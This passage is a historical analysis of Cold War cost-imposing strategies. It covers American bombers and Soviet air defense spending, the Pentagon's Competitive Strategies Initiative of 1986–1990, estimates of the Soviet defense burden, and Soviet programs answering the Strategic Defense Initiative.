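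The hardship ratio is even less certain because either country can come out ahead, depending on whether the two sums are divided by military budgets or by the size of the whole economy. Ekman puts Soviet military spending 50 percent above the American level, so dividing by military budgets lowers the ratio to about 0.63. Dividing by the size of the economy raises it. If the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one, for example, the ratio would be nearly 1.9.

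McNamara's restraint is the closest thing to a test of what Moscow would have spent on air defense without American bombers. From 1965 the size of American strategic forces leveled off, and the new bomber had been cancelled. The Soviet Union still kept investing heavily in air defense. Balzer takes this as a sign that American restraint could not relieve the Kremlin's fear for its survival. Ekman, citing the strategist Stephen Rosen, also allows that the air defense service might have been powerful enough to get its funding whatever the United States did. The test is imperfect because the United States still had its B-52s, which a Soviet general could hardly have ignored.

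The CIA's figures for the same period are weak evidence for the opposite view. No new American heavy bomber entered service, and air defense's share of Soviet military spending fell, as one would expect if American purchases had some effect on how much the Soviet Union spent on air defense. But Soviet spending on forces along the Chinese border grew more than twice as fast as defense spending overall, and that alone could have reduced air defense's share.

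The United States deployed the B-1B and large numbers of cruise missiles in the 1980s. A clear jump in Soviet air defense spending would support Marshall's case, but Balzer gives two different accounts, both citing Westwick. In 2024 he wrote that spending on air defense rose by 8 percent in the mid-1980s. In his Strategy Bridge essay, he wrote that Moscow's refusal to let air defense fall below 15 percent forced an 8 percent increase in annual defense budgets in the early 1980s. If air defense took 15 percent of the military budget, the second increase would be more than six times as large as the first.

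The smaller figure may not reflect any American effect. In the late 1970s the CIA expected Soviet defense spending to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year in the early 1980s, based on weapons already under development. An 8 percent rise in air defense spending over two years would not exceed that trend.

### Steering a habit

Marshall and Schlesinger were relying on Moscow's habit of spending on air defense, which was their answer to the charge that it would have spent the money anyway. Schlesinger had argued at RAND that an opponent's response depends more on its "internal group norms and values" than on the logic of the situation. He wanted analysts to find out what caught the attention of particular Soviet organizations. In his 1972 report, Marshall recommended "steering" the arms competition into areas where the United States had a comparative advantage. On this view, the Soviet air defense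 service could use each new American bomber to justify its budget at a time when ballistic missiles were making much of its work pointless. Without new bombers, that budget might have shrunk.

This is a good reason to think that a Soviet habit and an American strategy are compatible explanations, but we still have to subtract what the Soviet Union would have spent anyway. A strong habit makes a rival's response easier to predict, but it also means that the rival would have spent more of the money without encouragement. The ideal target would be a rival whose habits determine what it buys but not how much. The evidence that Soviet air defense fit this description is thin, consisting of a share that fell when the United States held back and a disputed figure of 8 percent.

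Part of the argument holds even if the bombers added nothing to the Soviet budget. If Moscow spent the same amount every year, but low-flying aircraft and then stealth kept making its radars and missiles obsolete, it got less protection for its money. This fits Ekman's broad idea of hardship and doesn't require guessing what Moscow would otherwise have spent.

Air defense may also have taken money from more dangerous Soviet weapons. As a historical example of such a diversion, Schelling cites Burton Klein's study of the German war economy, which found that up to a third of German military production went into defense against air attack at the height of the Allied bombing. But Germany had already committed all its resources to the war, so building an anti-aircraft gun very likely meant one fewer gun at the front. A government at peace has more room to pay for air defense without cutting other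 weapons. Schelling also warned that a cost matters outside the immediate contest only if the rival could have used the same resources elsewhere. A factory that builds interceptors could probably have built other combat aircraft, but an experienced radar crew was not much use to a tank army.

The Soviet record is mixed on whether air defense held back spending on offensive weapons. In the 1950s the Soviet Union had only a small intercontinental force, and Balzer wrote in an earlier essay that air defense had deprived it of resources. In a later essay he also blamed technical failure, because the first Soviet intercontinental missile was so unsuitable that Moscow had to curtail the program. By 1975 the Soviet Union had 1,572 land-based intercontinental missiles, compared with an American ceiling of 1,054, and it had kept up its air defenses while building them. If American bombers were meant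 to keep Moscow from buying threatening weapons, it still bought a great many, though it might have built even more missiles without the burden of air defense.

### When imposing costs can work

A strategy of imposing costs works only if the rival responds. For Schelling, a defense against the threat must be cheap enough to attract the rival and expensive enough to hurt. If no defense could have stopped a bomber, Moscow would have had no reason to buy one, and the United States would have paid for its bombers without imposing any cost. An undetectable bomber may therefore do little to drain a rival's budget, even if it is excellent in war. Ekman adds that the rival must see itself as competing in the chosen field. He thinks the Soviet Union mostly declined to compete with the Strategic Defense Initiative, whereas it had competed with American bombers from the start.

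The rival must also respond roughly as predicted. It may build a force to threaten your cities instead of defending its own, a response Schelling considered equally natural and much less welcome. American planners made this kind of mistake in the mid-1960s, when McNamara chose to put several separately aimed warheads on each missile to counter the missile defenses he expected the Soviet Union to build. According to Ekman, this created an incentive to strike first, which made crises more dangerous and took more than thirty years to remedy.

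A cheap countermeasure can defeat a competitive strategy even if the rival responds in the expected field. The Heritage Foundation's report gives an example, although it favored competitive strategies. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union fitted tanks with armor that sets off a small explosion when a missile hits, deflecting the warhead. This made nearly all of NATO's hand-held anti-tank weapons obsolete. Smoke, decoys or a line of trees could likewise defeat some of the advanced sensors the Pentagon hoped to use against Soviet tanks. The case for bombers is stronger on this point. Moscow seems to have found no cheap way to cover its whole border against low-flying aircraft, and the size of its air defenses is some evidence that it pursued an expensive one instead.

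A plan that meets all these conditions may still be too dangerous to try. Ekman advises against cost imposition when relations are precarious, because a rival that is suddenly at a great disadvantage may decide to fight. The bomber strategy played on Soviet fears of surprise attack, and in a crisis those fears could have hurt the United States too.

The side imposing the costs also has to sustain its own programs. Ekman would back only programs likely to survive 15 to 20 years of budget fights. Bombers could last that long because the Air Force wanted them for its own reasons and defended them through successive administrations.

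## The Pentagon's Competitive Strategies Initiative, 1986–1990

Caspar Weinberger hoped the Defense Department could routinely find competitive strategies, including some that, unlike the bombers, no service had asked for. On February 5, 1986, in his annual report to Congress, he announced that such strategies would be "a major theme" of the department for the rest of the Reagan administration. The program that followed, the Competitive Strategies Initiative, had practically stopped by the time Reagan left office in January 1989.

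Andre recorded the initiative's history in his review of November 1990. He worked for a contractor, Science Applications International Corporation, and wrote the review for the Competitive Strategies Office, the program's own staff. In September 1988 he had sent the head of the program's steering group a critique of its war games, so he had taken some part in the events. He is frank about the weaknesses of the program's analysis, but he treats opposition from the military mostly as obstruction.

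### Turning an idea into a routine

Weinberger acted largely on the advice of Graham Allison, the dean of Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, who had known Marshall at RAND. Weinberger called the initiative "less 'new' than 'true'", and Marshall agreed that officials had tried to shape Soviet spending before. But Marshall recalled that those officials had done little detailed analysis because the benefits seemed almost self-evident to them. Weinberger wanted people throughout the department to do such analysis systematically and use the results in the budget.

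The regular budget process gave the services little reason to pursue competitive strategies, because it mostly tried to repair American weaknesses. When Weinberger's staff asked the services which of their programs supported the initiative, an official in one service replied that its current budget proposal was "a competitive strategy".

The new method had three steps: an American move, the likely Soviet response, and an American counter-response. Planning began five years out, where the Pentagon's existing program ended, and extended fifteen, twenty or more years ahead. Planners had to think through all three steps before recommending the first, because a promising move may look worse after the rival responds. Andre gives the American decision to put several warheads on each missile as an example. A move could also be a change in doctrine, training or organization rather than a new weapon.

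The planners looked for "leverage", by which they meant one or more of six effects on the Soviet Union:

- It would shift resources to less threatening forces or doctrine.
- It would keep forces that were easy to defeat.
- Its existing capabilities would become obsolete, which the planners equated with imposing costs.
- It would face the United States in fields where American forces had a lasting advantage in skill.
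- It would meet important American capabilities that it had not expected.
- It would lose confidence in a major part of its own military power.

Some of these effects conflict. A rival will keep spending on easily defeated forces only while it believes they are effective, so a planner who undermines that confidence may also push it to buy something better.

*Case Studies in Strategic Planning* (Tritten, 1990), whose sponsors included Marshall's office and the Competitive Strategies Office, contains a critique of the method by two Navy officers. They disliked the Pentagon's comparison with a chess match because chess players can see all the pieces, obey the same rules and take turns. They also thought the method assumed that American purchases drive Soviet ones, which is very hard to verify. For example, Soviet leaders may have built up their air defenses partly because of the American spy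 planes that flew over their country in the late 1950s, and not only because of the B-52.

This charge is awkward for a program descended from Marshall's work, because he had started out by rejecting the action-reaction view of Soviet forces. The program's staff acknowledged in a fact sheet that an opponent's actions only partly determine what a country buys. But the three-step method, which had planners write down the Soviet response to an American move, included no obvious place for what the Soviet military would have done anyway.

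### The council and its staff

Weinberger chaired a Competitive Strategies Council of the department's most senior people, including the Joint Chiefs and the civilian heads of the services. It met six times between May 21, 1987 and September 15, 1988. A steering group below it proposed topics and supervised temporary task forces, which each had ninety days to study them. Allison and Dennis Kloske, an adviser to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, led the steering group. After Weinberger and Allison left in late 1987, Kloske led it alone under the new Secretary, Frank Carlucci. The day-to-day staff was four officers and an assistant, all in temporary posts, who worked in a former conference room on the ground floor of the Pentagon.

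Weinberger had placed the program in his own office so that new ideas could reach him without passing through layers of bureaucracy. This position gave the program authority but also made it depend on the Secretary's interest.

The services soon proved reluctant to set priorities. To help the steering group choose topics, Weinberger had asked the Joint Chiefs to list the main tasks that American forces had to be able to carry out. Their staff produced a first draft in June 1987 and a final draft, still full of caveats, sixteen months later. Andre attributes the delay to old disputes among the services over which of them should do what. By the time the final draft was ready, the department's leaders had picked the subjects for both task forces without it.

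### Four strategies for a war in Europe

Task Force I began work on July 20, 1987. Its fifteen members studied a large conventional war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, centered in Europe. The council chose this subject partly because defending Europe took up so much of the budget, and partly because there was plenty of data for what was effectively a trial run of the method.

The intelligence agencies supplied a list of Soviet weaknesses. At the meeting where they took on the job, one of their chiefs said that, as far as he knew, they had never before met as a group to discuss a major security issue. The task force began with more than 100 vulnerabilities and narrowed these to 38 "leverage points", of which 19 were of direct military interest to the Defense Department. It combined some of these, dropped others, and proposed four strategies in its final report of November 1987.

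One strategy was for NATO to attack the main Soviet air bases in phases, starting with unmanned aircraft, to reduce the number of missions Soviet pilots could fly.

Another was meant to stop Soviet tanks from breaking through NATO's front. The task force wanted a network of sensors, command posts and mobile long-range weapons that could hit moving targets from beyond the reach of Soviet artillery. Soviet officers already called such a system a "reconnaissance-strike complex". In 1989 the Heritage Foundation described its planned equipment. A radar aircraft called JSTARS would track tanks far behind the front and send their positions to launchers whose missiles could fly almost 100 miles. Some artillery shells would release small munitions that drifted down by parachute and searched for a tank to fire at. By one estimate, each such shell would destroy about fifteen times as many tanks as an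 ordinary shell.

The task force also wanted to disrupt Soviet command. It expected Soviet commanders near the front to rely on options prepared in advance. If NATO blocked those options, decisions would pass to higher headquarters, which NATO would attack or deceive before they could organize a response. Some members at first assumed that these headquarters would lack initiative, as junior commanders did. Andre says it took the group some time to understand that higher-level Soviet planning was sophisticated and flexible.

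The last strategy the task force recommended was to prepare American and allied forces for large conventional offensives in more than one region, because it believed that Moscow wanted to avoid a long war in several parts of the world at once.

All the council members who reviewed the proposals judged the first three feasible, but they disagreed about the fourth, the global strategy. The Secretary of the Navy, whose service would have played a large part in it, ranked it first. The Secretaries of the Army and the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency called it infeasible. The commanders of American forces around the world thought all four could work, but their rankings generally followed their own interests. The Atlantic and Pacific commanders put the global strategy first, while the commander in Europe put it last.

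In June 1988 a committee of intelligence chiefs gave the most useful review. They found that the assumptions about Soviet vulnerabilities were essentially sound for every strategy except the global one, and that the recommendations could strengthen deterrence if NATO committed itself to them. The global strategy assumed nine vulnerabilities, of which the chiefs judged one valid, five valid only under certain conditions, and three invalid. They called this strategy "not viable as proposed", but thought parts of it might work if NATO applied it selectively.

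The two Navy officers in Tritten's collection noticed that the four proposals fitted well with what the services already planned to do, including AirLand Battle and the B-2 bomber. Andre, by contrast, emphasizes that the task force's list of promising capabilities featured sensors, mines, unmanned aircraft and precise munitions, and hardly mentioned manned aircraft or other major systems that the services usually put first. Both observations can be right, since a general could recognize his own doctrine in the report and still worry about which weapons he would have to give up to pay for the new capabilities.

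### A long-range plan with a short horizon

Andre's most damaging criticism is that Task Force I barely used the method it was supposed to test. It spent most of its ninety days organizing itself and developing the American first move, which left little time for the Soviet response and even less for the American counter-response. He says that in practice the group looked about five years ahead instead of fifteen or more.

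The group also did not seriously compare different ways of reaching the same goal. Members settled on a few ideas early and spent the rest of the time refining them, as Andre says officers often do in military schools.

The planners also lacked a forecast of how the Soviet Union might develop. They asked the intelligence agencies for a paper on this as background for all the other work, and the analysts came back with an outline that began with changes in military doctrine over the short to middle term and left politics and economics until later. Despite repeated requests, they never produced a satisfactory paper. The program was trying to exploit "enduring" Soviet weaknesses without an agreed view of what the Soviet Union would be like over the period. The Soviet Union dissolved within about four years of the first task force.

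Better intelligence might not have predicted that, but a paper that treated political and economic collapse as one possibility would at least have led planners to ask which of their strategies would still be worth funding if it happened.

### What the war games could show

In February 1988 the council gave a new War Game Committee about six months to test the four strategies. The Joint Staff, the officers who work for the Joint Chiefs, said its gaming specialists were too busy, so the committee used three outside organizations. BDM International and the Institute for Defense Analyses ran computer models of combat, and Booz-Allen and Hamilton organized two political-military exercises with specialists playing the Soviet side.

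The committee concluded that the task force's recommendations would strengthen deterrence and told the council so on September 15, 1988. According to Aviation Week's *Pentagon Officials to Push Ahead on Competitive Strategies Doctrine* (1988), Carlucci gave the initiative preliminary approval that same day, after hearing the results. The Heritage Foundation dates the task force's findings to September 1988, though they were almost a year old by then.

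The games did not justify so much confidence. In the baseline, NATO fought with its existing forces and plans. In the comparison, the committee gave NATO both new weapons and new ideas about how to fight. If NATO did better, nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from the weapons and how much from the ideas. To separate them, the committee would have needed two more sets of runs, one with new ideas and old weapons and one with old ideas and new weapons.

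The Joint Staff pointed this out, and Andre admits it was technically right. He adds that the new ideas might have made a significant difference with existing weapons, for much less money. That would have been the most useful finding from the games, but the committee had not tested the new ideas with existing weapons.

The computer models were also poorly suited to the proposals. They represented a war as a front line moving back and forth and calculated losses from a few types of firepower. The task force's main idea was to connect sensors, communications and weapons into a single network, and the models had no good way to show the value of such a network.

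The committee also lacked the time to run its simulations repeatedly to see whether small changes in the assumptions would reverse the outcome. It did not have to stay within a fixed budget, so it never tested whether NATO would still do better after cutting older forces to pay for the new ones. It had to leave out most of the relevant secret weapons programs.

In January 1989 Andy Ireland, a Republican congressman, asked the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, to examine the games. Its analysts reviewed their overall design and assessed whether the results supported the Pentagon's claim that the new strategies were a more effective way to fight in Europe than some alternatives. They published their findings in May 1990 as "Computer Simulations Did Not Clearly Validate Competitive Strategies".

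Andre replies that the auditors raised no major problem that people in the program did not already know about, and that the auditors should have waited for the follow-up studies. His reply is fair to the committee, which had begun listing the gaps in its work as soon as it finished. But it does not support the Pentagon's claim, because if the people who ran the games already knew that they had not tested how sensitive their results were, then Carlucci had given his preliminary approval on weak evidence.

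The follow-up studies never filled the gap. The Pentagon set aside $600,000 for them in February 1989 and assigned them to its own program analysts. In June the studies' manager wrote that questions about cost and trade-offs would have to wait "until we know if the initial analysis is of any value". The analysts planned to study first how much each group of weapons contributed to the outcome, and then Soviet countermeasures. They had nearly finished the first phase when their chief stopped the work, apparently because almost nothing else was happening in the program.

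### The case for the Joint Staff

Early press reports put the cost of the weapons used in the games at $15 billion to $60 billion over six years, or $2.5 billion to $10 billion a year. The Heritage Foundation reports that later Pentagon estimates were $20 billion to $25 billion a year, on top of existing budget plans. Even if the allies shared the cost, it could have taken 5 to 10 percent of NATO's total defense spending.

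NATO could not easily have spread this spending over a longer period. A member of the task force told the Heritage Foundation that success depended on fielding the weapons quickly and in large numbers, before Moscow could respond. Without a much larger budget, the money would have had to come from existing forces. If NATO gave up tanks to pay for the new weapons and they performed worse than expected, it would be weaker than before. Supporters promised to cut only programs that were unnecessary or poor value, but offered few details.

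Competitive strategies were supposed to make competition cheaper for the side that used them, so the Pentagon needed to know what Moscow would spend in response to the weapons. The Heritage Foundation suggests that countering stealth aircraft could cost "tens of billions of rubles", but gives no basis for the figure. Smoke and decoys could defeat some of the other weapons, so NATO might have spent $20 billion a year while Moscow spent far less on countermeasures such as smoke generators, a very poor cost-exchange ratio for NATO.

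When Kloske met the Joint Chiefs on September 26, 1988, they expressed general support for the concept but thought he was moving too fast. The department was then preparing its budget for fiscal year 1990, and the chiefs argued that the program could not properly inform budget decisions before fiscal year 1992. They also said the war games were preliminary and had ignored trade-offs. Andre agrees that the games ignored trade-offs.

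The Joint Staff then did its own review, which it finished in December 1989. It considered how much the weapons would cost and whether industry could produce enough of them. It assumed a global war and a limited budget, and allowed for Soviet countermeasures, damaged communications and arms control. The War Game Committee had not had the time or the instructions to do most of this. The reviewers saw merit in some of the work, had serious reservations about whether the country could afford and produce the weapons, and suggested ways around some of the obstacles. Colin Powell, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Secretary of Defense that the insights would be "most useful" in deciding what forces to keep as budgets fell.

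This is hard to reconcile with Andre's claim that the Joint Staff was hostile to the program from the beginning. He accuses the Joint Staff of trying first to prevent the initiative, then to discredit it, control it and silence its best advocates. He also reports a widespread feeling that some senior officers had tacitly agreed to delay decisions by demanding more analysis. But the program still needed most of the analysis they wanted.

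He has better evidence that the Joint Chiefs wanted control. In November 1988 staff warned Kloske in a memo that the chiefs were considering a proposal to place themselves between his steering group and the council. The Heritage Foundation reports that their vice chairman, General Robert Herres, insisted on sending the program's recommendations through the regular planning and budget process, which would in effect have given the chiefs a veto. The chiefs had an institutional reason to want one, since they approved the country's war plans and the task force was proposing a different way to fight a war in Europe. They could have been protecting their authority even if they were right about the analysis.

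### Why the services worried about their budgets

Weinberger had intended from the start to give the chosen strategies priority in the budget. In February 1988 Carlucci asked the services to preserve the task force's main concepts in their budget proposals, but said the concepts needed refinement before anyone decided what to buy. The next month, the program's staff noted with satisfaction that the department's new planning guidance put competitive strategies first. Deputy Secretary William Taft also signed a list of programs for special protection, according to the Navy officers in Tritten's collection.

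A protected program leaves a service with less freedom over the rest of its budget. The officers cite reports that some in the Navy feared losing out, because Task Force I had concentrated on Central Europe, where the Army and the Air Force would do most of the fighting. The Air Force also had reasons to be wary. The task force wanted more air-dropped mines, which the Air Force did not favor, and unmanned aircraft to lead attacks that pilots would otherwise have led. Andre praises the courage of the Air Force officer who proposed this, and says he knew he was taking a professional risk.

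Andre thinks these fears exaggerated what the program could do. It was supposed to add a few promising items to a large budget, and the Secretary and his boards would still make the decisions. But the cost estimates had reached $20 billion a year, so the services could hardly have known that it would stop at a few items.

### The memorandum of November 30, 1988

The open conflict began over secret weapons. The Pentagon hides some projects, known as "special access" or "black" programs, even from most officials with security clearances. The War Game Committee asked for information about these programs as soon as it started work in March 1988, and waited months for an answer. On October 28 Carlucci ordered officials to apply the relevant programs to the war games and report by December 15. His staff picked seventeen and planned a meeting to assess them, starting on November 29 at Andrews Air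 Force Base.

Officials postponed the meeting while the Joint Staff raised objections. On November 30 Taft sent Kloske a memorandum that put the work on secret programs "on hold for the duration of this Administration". He also called for a new analysis of whether the task force's results were reliable and valid. He wrote that the war games would have to reflect current war plans and assumptions before they could include any secret program.

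Andre believes this memorandum effectively derailed the initiative. He objects particularly to the requirement about current plans, because the program existed to look for ways of fighting that were not in those plans. In his account, the services, the Joint Staff and some others arranged for the memorandum to reach Carlucci, who told Taft to sign it. They feared for their existing programs and resented Kloske, who they thought was getting too far ahead of the department. Andre presents this as the common view among people close to the program and says independent sources, whom he does not name, confirmed it.

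The opponents may also have worried about leaks, since the risk grew with the number of people who knew about a secret program. They may also have feared that a program that did badly in the games would lose its funding, though a Secretary of Defense ought to want to know about poor results. Carlucci had allowed the reversal of his own order within about five weeks.

### How the program lapsed

Task Force II failed next. Since July 1988, its nine members had been studying how the United States could use accurate long-range conventional weapons for strategic purposes. They proposed exploiting the vulnerability of the Soviet homeland, of the industry and supplies that would support a war, and of the Soviet weapons development process, and they recommended information warfare. Reviewers found the report, dated December 23, 1988, too general to act on because it identified targets without explaining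 how to achieve the intended effects. The department had refused the group's request for money to run planning games with experts on Soviet thinking. The group never briefed the council, which had stopped meeting.

George Bush endorsed competitive strategies in two presidential debates and two foreign policy speeches in September and October 1988. But after he became president, his Secretary of Defense, Richard Cheney, at first showed no interest in reviving the initiative. In March 1989 Norman Augustine, the head of the defense company Martin Marietta and chairman of an outside panel that advised the program, wrote Cheney a personal memorandum about its future. After several weeks the memorandum came back with the initials of Cheney's assistants on it. The program's staff later learned that the assistants had never given it to him.

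Under Cheney, the Defense Department moved the Competitive Strategies Office from the Secretary's own staff to a position five levels below him. As the office's officers left for their next postings, the department replaced only one. For most of the year before Andre wrote, the office had one officer and no administrative support. In July 1990 a senior official did set up a group to consider how to adapt competitive strategies to new conditions, and the group was still meeting that November.

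In December 1988, a week after Taft's memorandum, Mikhail Gorbachev announced large cuts in Soviet forces. The Heritage Foundation calculated that the Warsaw Pact would still have about twice as many tanks as NATO after the cuts. But communist governments across Eastern Europe began to fall in late 1989, and the invasion that Task Force I had prepared for became very unlikely. The program had already lost its council, its backers in the Secretary's office and most of its momentum before these events, so they did not stop it, but they removed the most obvious reason to start it again.

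### More effect in Moscow than in Washington?

Andre concludes that the initiative was "at least a qualified success". He credits it with producing new ideas for combined operations, involving people at many levels, and prompting the American command in Europe to prepare its own action plan. He also reports that some officers came to think less about their own service and more about the forces as a whole.

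The initiative failed by Weinberger's original standard. The council never recommended a decision that related directly to the long-term competition with the Soviet Union, and the Secretary never made one. Carlucci's request to the services had kept options open in the budget without choosing any of them. Andre writes that discussions in the steering group and the council "invariably led only to still more deliberations".

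Andre suggests that the program may have had more effect in the Soviet Union than in the United States, citing the Soviet press as evidence. Between the fall of 1987 and the winter of 1988, scores of articles about the initiative appeared in publications such as *Pravda*, the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* and the Communist Party journal *Kommunist*. Georgiy Arbatov, director of the Soviet institute for the study of the United States and Canada, was behind many of them. Some articles attacked Kloske and the Secretary of Defense personally. Andre concludes that Soviet analysts took the program very seriously, understood it well, and foresaw dangers for their country that the Americans running it had played down or missed.

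In 1988 three Soviet analysts, Vitaliy Zhurkin, Sergey Karaganov and Andrey Kortunov, described the Competitive Strategies Initiative in *Kommunist* as a strategy to bankrupt the Soviet Union, according to a summary in Tritten's collection. They treated the Strategic Defense Initiative and American limits on technology transfer as parts of it. Reagan had announced the missile-defense program three years before Weinberger's initiative began, so the analysts were reacting to American policy in general at least as much as to the council's work.

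The articles are good evidence that the program attracted attention and some alarm, but much weaker evidence that it changed Soviet behavior. Soviet editors published what the authorities wanted people to read, and Andre thinks Moscow may have wanted the program cancelled. Kloske's staff also had a reason to emphasize the reaction. They sent the council a collection of Soviet quotations in December 1988, just after Taft's memorandum had put much of their work on hold. Nothing in the collection, as Andre describes it, shows that Moscow bought a different weapon or moved money because of what it had read about the initiative.

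## Whether American pressure strained the Soviet economy

Soviet analysts charged in *Kommunist* that the United States was trying to bankrupt their country. Admirers of American policy later boasted of the same thing. Peter Schweizer's *Victory* (1994), for example, credits the Reagan administration with a secret strategy that hastened the Soviet collapse. Much of the reputation of competitive strategies rests on such stories.

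Arguments that American pressure strained the Soviet economy combine three propositions: that military spending was crushing the economy, that American actions had pushed this spending up, and that the strain changed Soviet policy or even ended the Cold War. Each could be true without the next. A country can overspend on its military without pressure from a rival, and a government in economic trouble may become more aggressive.

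### How heavy the burden was

The defense burden is military spending divided by total economic output. The Soviet government published no usable figure for either, so Western analysts had to estimate both. In *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, Noren describes how the CIA estimated the size of the economy from Soviet handbooks, journals and newspapers. To compare it with the American economy, the analysts worked out what rubles and dollars would buy.

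CIA analysts estimated Soviet military spending largely by counting forces and working out what they cost in rubles, so their estimates depended on how efficient they thought Soviet arms factories were. In 1976 the CIA concluded that it had greatly overestimated that efficiency, and it roughly doubled its spending estimate. The forces were no larger than before, but they now seemed a much heavier burden on the economy. Business Week called the change an "abrupt about-face" and reported that the agency had not yet produced consistent figures for earlier years.

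The published estimates therefore don't form a single series. In the table below, the figures up to the 1960s come from the historian Marc Trachtenberg's *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018), those for the 1970s from Business Week, and those for the 1980s from Brooks and Wohlforth's *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000).

| Period | Military share of Soviet output | Whose estimate |
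|---|---|---|
| Korean War | about 15% | CIA |
| Mid-1950s | about 13% | CIA |
| 1960s | about 9% | CIA |
| 1970–75 | 11–13% | CIA, after its revision |
| 1975 | 14–15% | Critics of the CIA |
| 1980 | 15% | CIA, later calculation |
| Early 1980s | 20% | Clifford Gaddy, from the share of workers in defense |

Marshall's office suspected that even the CIA's revised figures were too low. The disagreement was partly over ruble prices and partly over the size of the economy. If the military takes 15 units from an economy that produces 100, the burden is 15 percent, but if the economy produces only 75, the same forces take 20 percent.

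Analysts also disagreed about which costs to include. The Central Committee put foreign aid alone at 2 percent of output, and the Soviet Union also supplied Eastern Europe with cheap fuel and subsidized loans. Rush Greenslade, a leading CIA economist, began *The Many Burdens of Defense in the Soviet Union* with a comic verse that ended "Burden, burden, who's got the burden now?" The verse listed possible measures of the burden, including rubles, dollars, engineers and lost steel.

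After the Cold War, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan accused the CIA of making the Soviet economy look three times its real size. If he was right about the economy and the CIA was right about what the forces cost, a military burden of 15 percent would really have been 45 percent. Trachtenberg finds the evidence for such a large error weak. He thinks that the CIA's figures were probably too high, but that an economy as small as some critics supposed could not have built the Soviet military. According to the CIA, an outside panel that Congress commissioned in 1991 found flaws in how the agency had compared the Soviet and American economies but judged most of its reports on Soviet growth satisfactory.

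Brooks and Wohlforth settle on a Soviet defense burden of 15 to 20 percent of output in the early 1980s, "at least four times the U.S. level". That multiple is too high for most of the range, since the United States was spending about 5 or 6 percent, but the Soviet burden was still extraordinary for a country at peace. A more exact figure may not be very useful. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Assessing Sustainability of Command Economies and Totalitarian Regimes* (2018), Marshall and Abram Shulsky warn that elaborate methods can make poor and possibly manipulated data look objective. They advise asking what motives the data's suppliers had and looking for other kinds of evidence, even if more subjective.

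Whether the military burden was crushing depends on how it affected growth. In January 1964 the CIA attributed much of a sharp slowdown to defense spending, which had risen by about a third in four years. By 1970 its analysts had changed their minds. The economy had grown fast in the 1950s, when the military took 13 to 15 percent of output, and slowed in the 1960s, when it took about 9 percent. One analyst called the military explanation a "bugaboo". Military spending hadn't deprived industry of investment either, since investment rose from 23 percent of output in the late 1950s to 27 percent by 1969 and stayed at least that high until 1987.

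The deeper problem was that the Soviet Union was getting less out of its workers and machines. Economists measure this by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that added labor and capital don't explain. By the CIA's 1967 figures, productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year in the late 1950s but only 0.6 percent in the early 1960s. A 1977 study found that it had fallen in the early 1970s. Soviet industry had already copied the foreign technologies that were easy to copy, and central planning was better suited to building steel mills than to running a complicated modern economy. A 1970 CIA paper found "strongly diminishing" returns to new investment, so moving money from tanks to factories would have produced less growth than one might hope.

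This may understate the damage, because the military also had first claim on scarce engineers and scientists. When the CIA studied the industrial slump again in 1983, it listed the military's priority among the causes, along with shortages of raw materials, slower growth in energy supplies and overloaded railways. The military burden probably worsened the economy's problems, but the economic system would still have been failing with a much smaller army.

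### Whether Reagan's buildup raised it

The Reagan administration meant to exploit this weakness. In May 1982 William Clark, the national security adviser, said that the United States must force the Soviet Union "to bear the brunt of its economic shortcomings". Trachtenberg (2014), in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, reports that officials spoke of a "cost-imposing strategy". Drawing on the historian Hal Brands, he says they wanted to push Moscow into a reasonable settlement, not to destroy the Soviet system. But they also had to stress the Soviet threat to persuade Congress to pay for the buildup, so official intelligence papers played down how far economic trouble was limiting Soviet military spending.

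There is little sign that Soviet military spending grew faster after 1981, though one would expect it to have done so if the American buildup had imposed large costs. The CIA later calculated that spending had grown by 2.5 percent a year in the 1970s, slightly less than the economy, and that weapons purchases had leveled off late in the decade. The Soviet Union outspent the United States in those years largely because the Americans cut back after Vietnam. In 1982, while the American military budget was climbing, Leonid Brezhnev gathered his military leaders to lecture them about keeping costs under control. Brooks and Wohlforth write that Brezhnev and his two successors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, capped the growth in military spending before Mikhail Gorbachev took over in March 1985.

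The same article reports that the defense burden was rising in the early and mid-1980s. Both statements can be true, because the burden rises whenever the economy grows more slowly than the military budget. Suppose the burden starts at 15 percent and military spending keeps growing by 2.5 percent a year, while economic growth drops to 1 percent. After five years the burden is above 16 percent, even though military spending has not accelerated. A rising burden is therefore weak evidence that Moscow was responding to Reagan.

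Part of the pressure to spend came from inside the Soviet Union. According to the History News Network's summary, a study that Marshall sponsored found that the defense industry, not the high command, was a key driver of the growth in the number of weapons. Marshall and Loftus had made a similar argument in 1963.

The buildup may still have imposed a cost by keeping Soviet leaders from making cuts they would otherwise have made, but that cost would not show up as faster growth in spending. The argument is reasonable but, as with the bombers, hard to test.

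### Missile defense as a test case

The Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative is easier to examine because historians have internal Soviet papers on it. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) draws on the archive of Vitalii Kataev, who was a senior adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry from 1974 to 1990.

At first the program made little difference to Soviet planning. The commission that supervised the defense industry scheduled about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, a few months after Reagan's speech, and none dealt with anything related to it. An expert panel under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers already knew some of the difficulties from their own program for shooting down warheads with lasers, which the government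 had closed in 1978.

Soviet weapons designers were more enthusiastic because they saw a chance to advance their own projects. On July 15, 1985, the leadership approved two huge research programs. D-20 covered ground-based missile defenses, including the system around Moscow, and SK-1000 covered defenses in space and weapons against satellites. The leaders wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case they needed it, but did not commit to deploying anything.

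On paper, SK-1000 was comparable in scale to the American effort, but most of the money would have been spent without Reagan's speech. Most of the projects were older than the speech. The program also included nearly every Soviet satellite and launcher then under development, as well as the Mir space station, probably because industry hoped the new label would make funding more secure.

Skif, a space-based laser for attacking satellites, is an example. Work on it started in 1976, but by 1984 the designers still had no laser suitable for use in space. The 1985 decision made them hurry to launch a mock-up. By the time it was ready, Gorbachev was seeking an arms agreement and a weapons test in orbit would have embarrassed him, so officials canceled most of the experiments on board. The mock-up took off in May 1987 but failed to reach orbit because of a software error. By September, all work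 on its successor had stopped.

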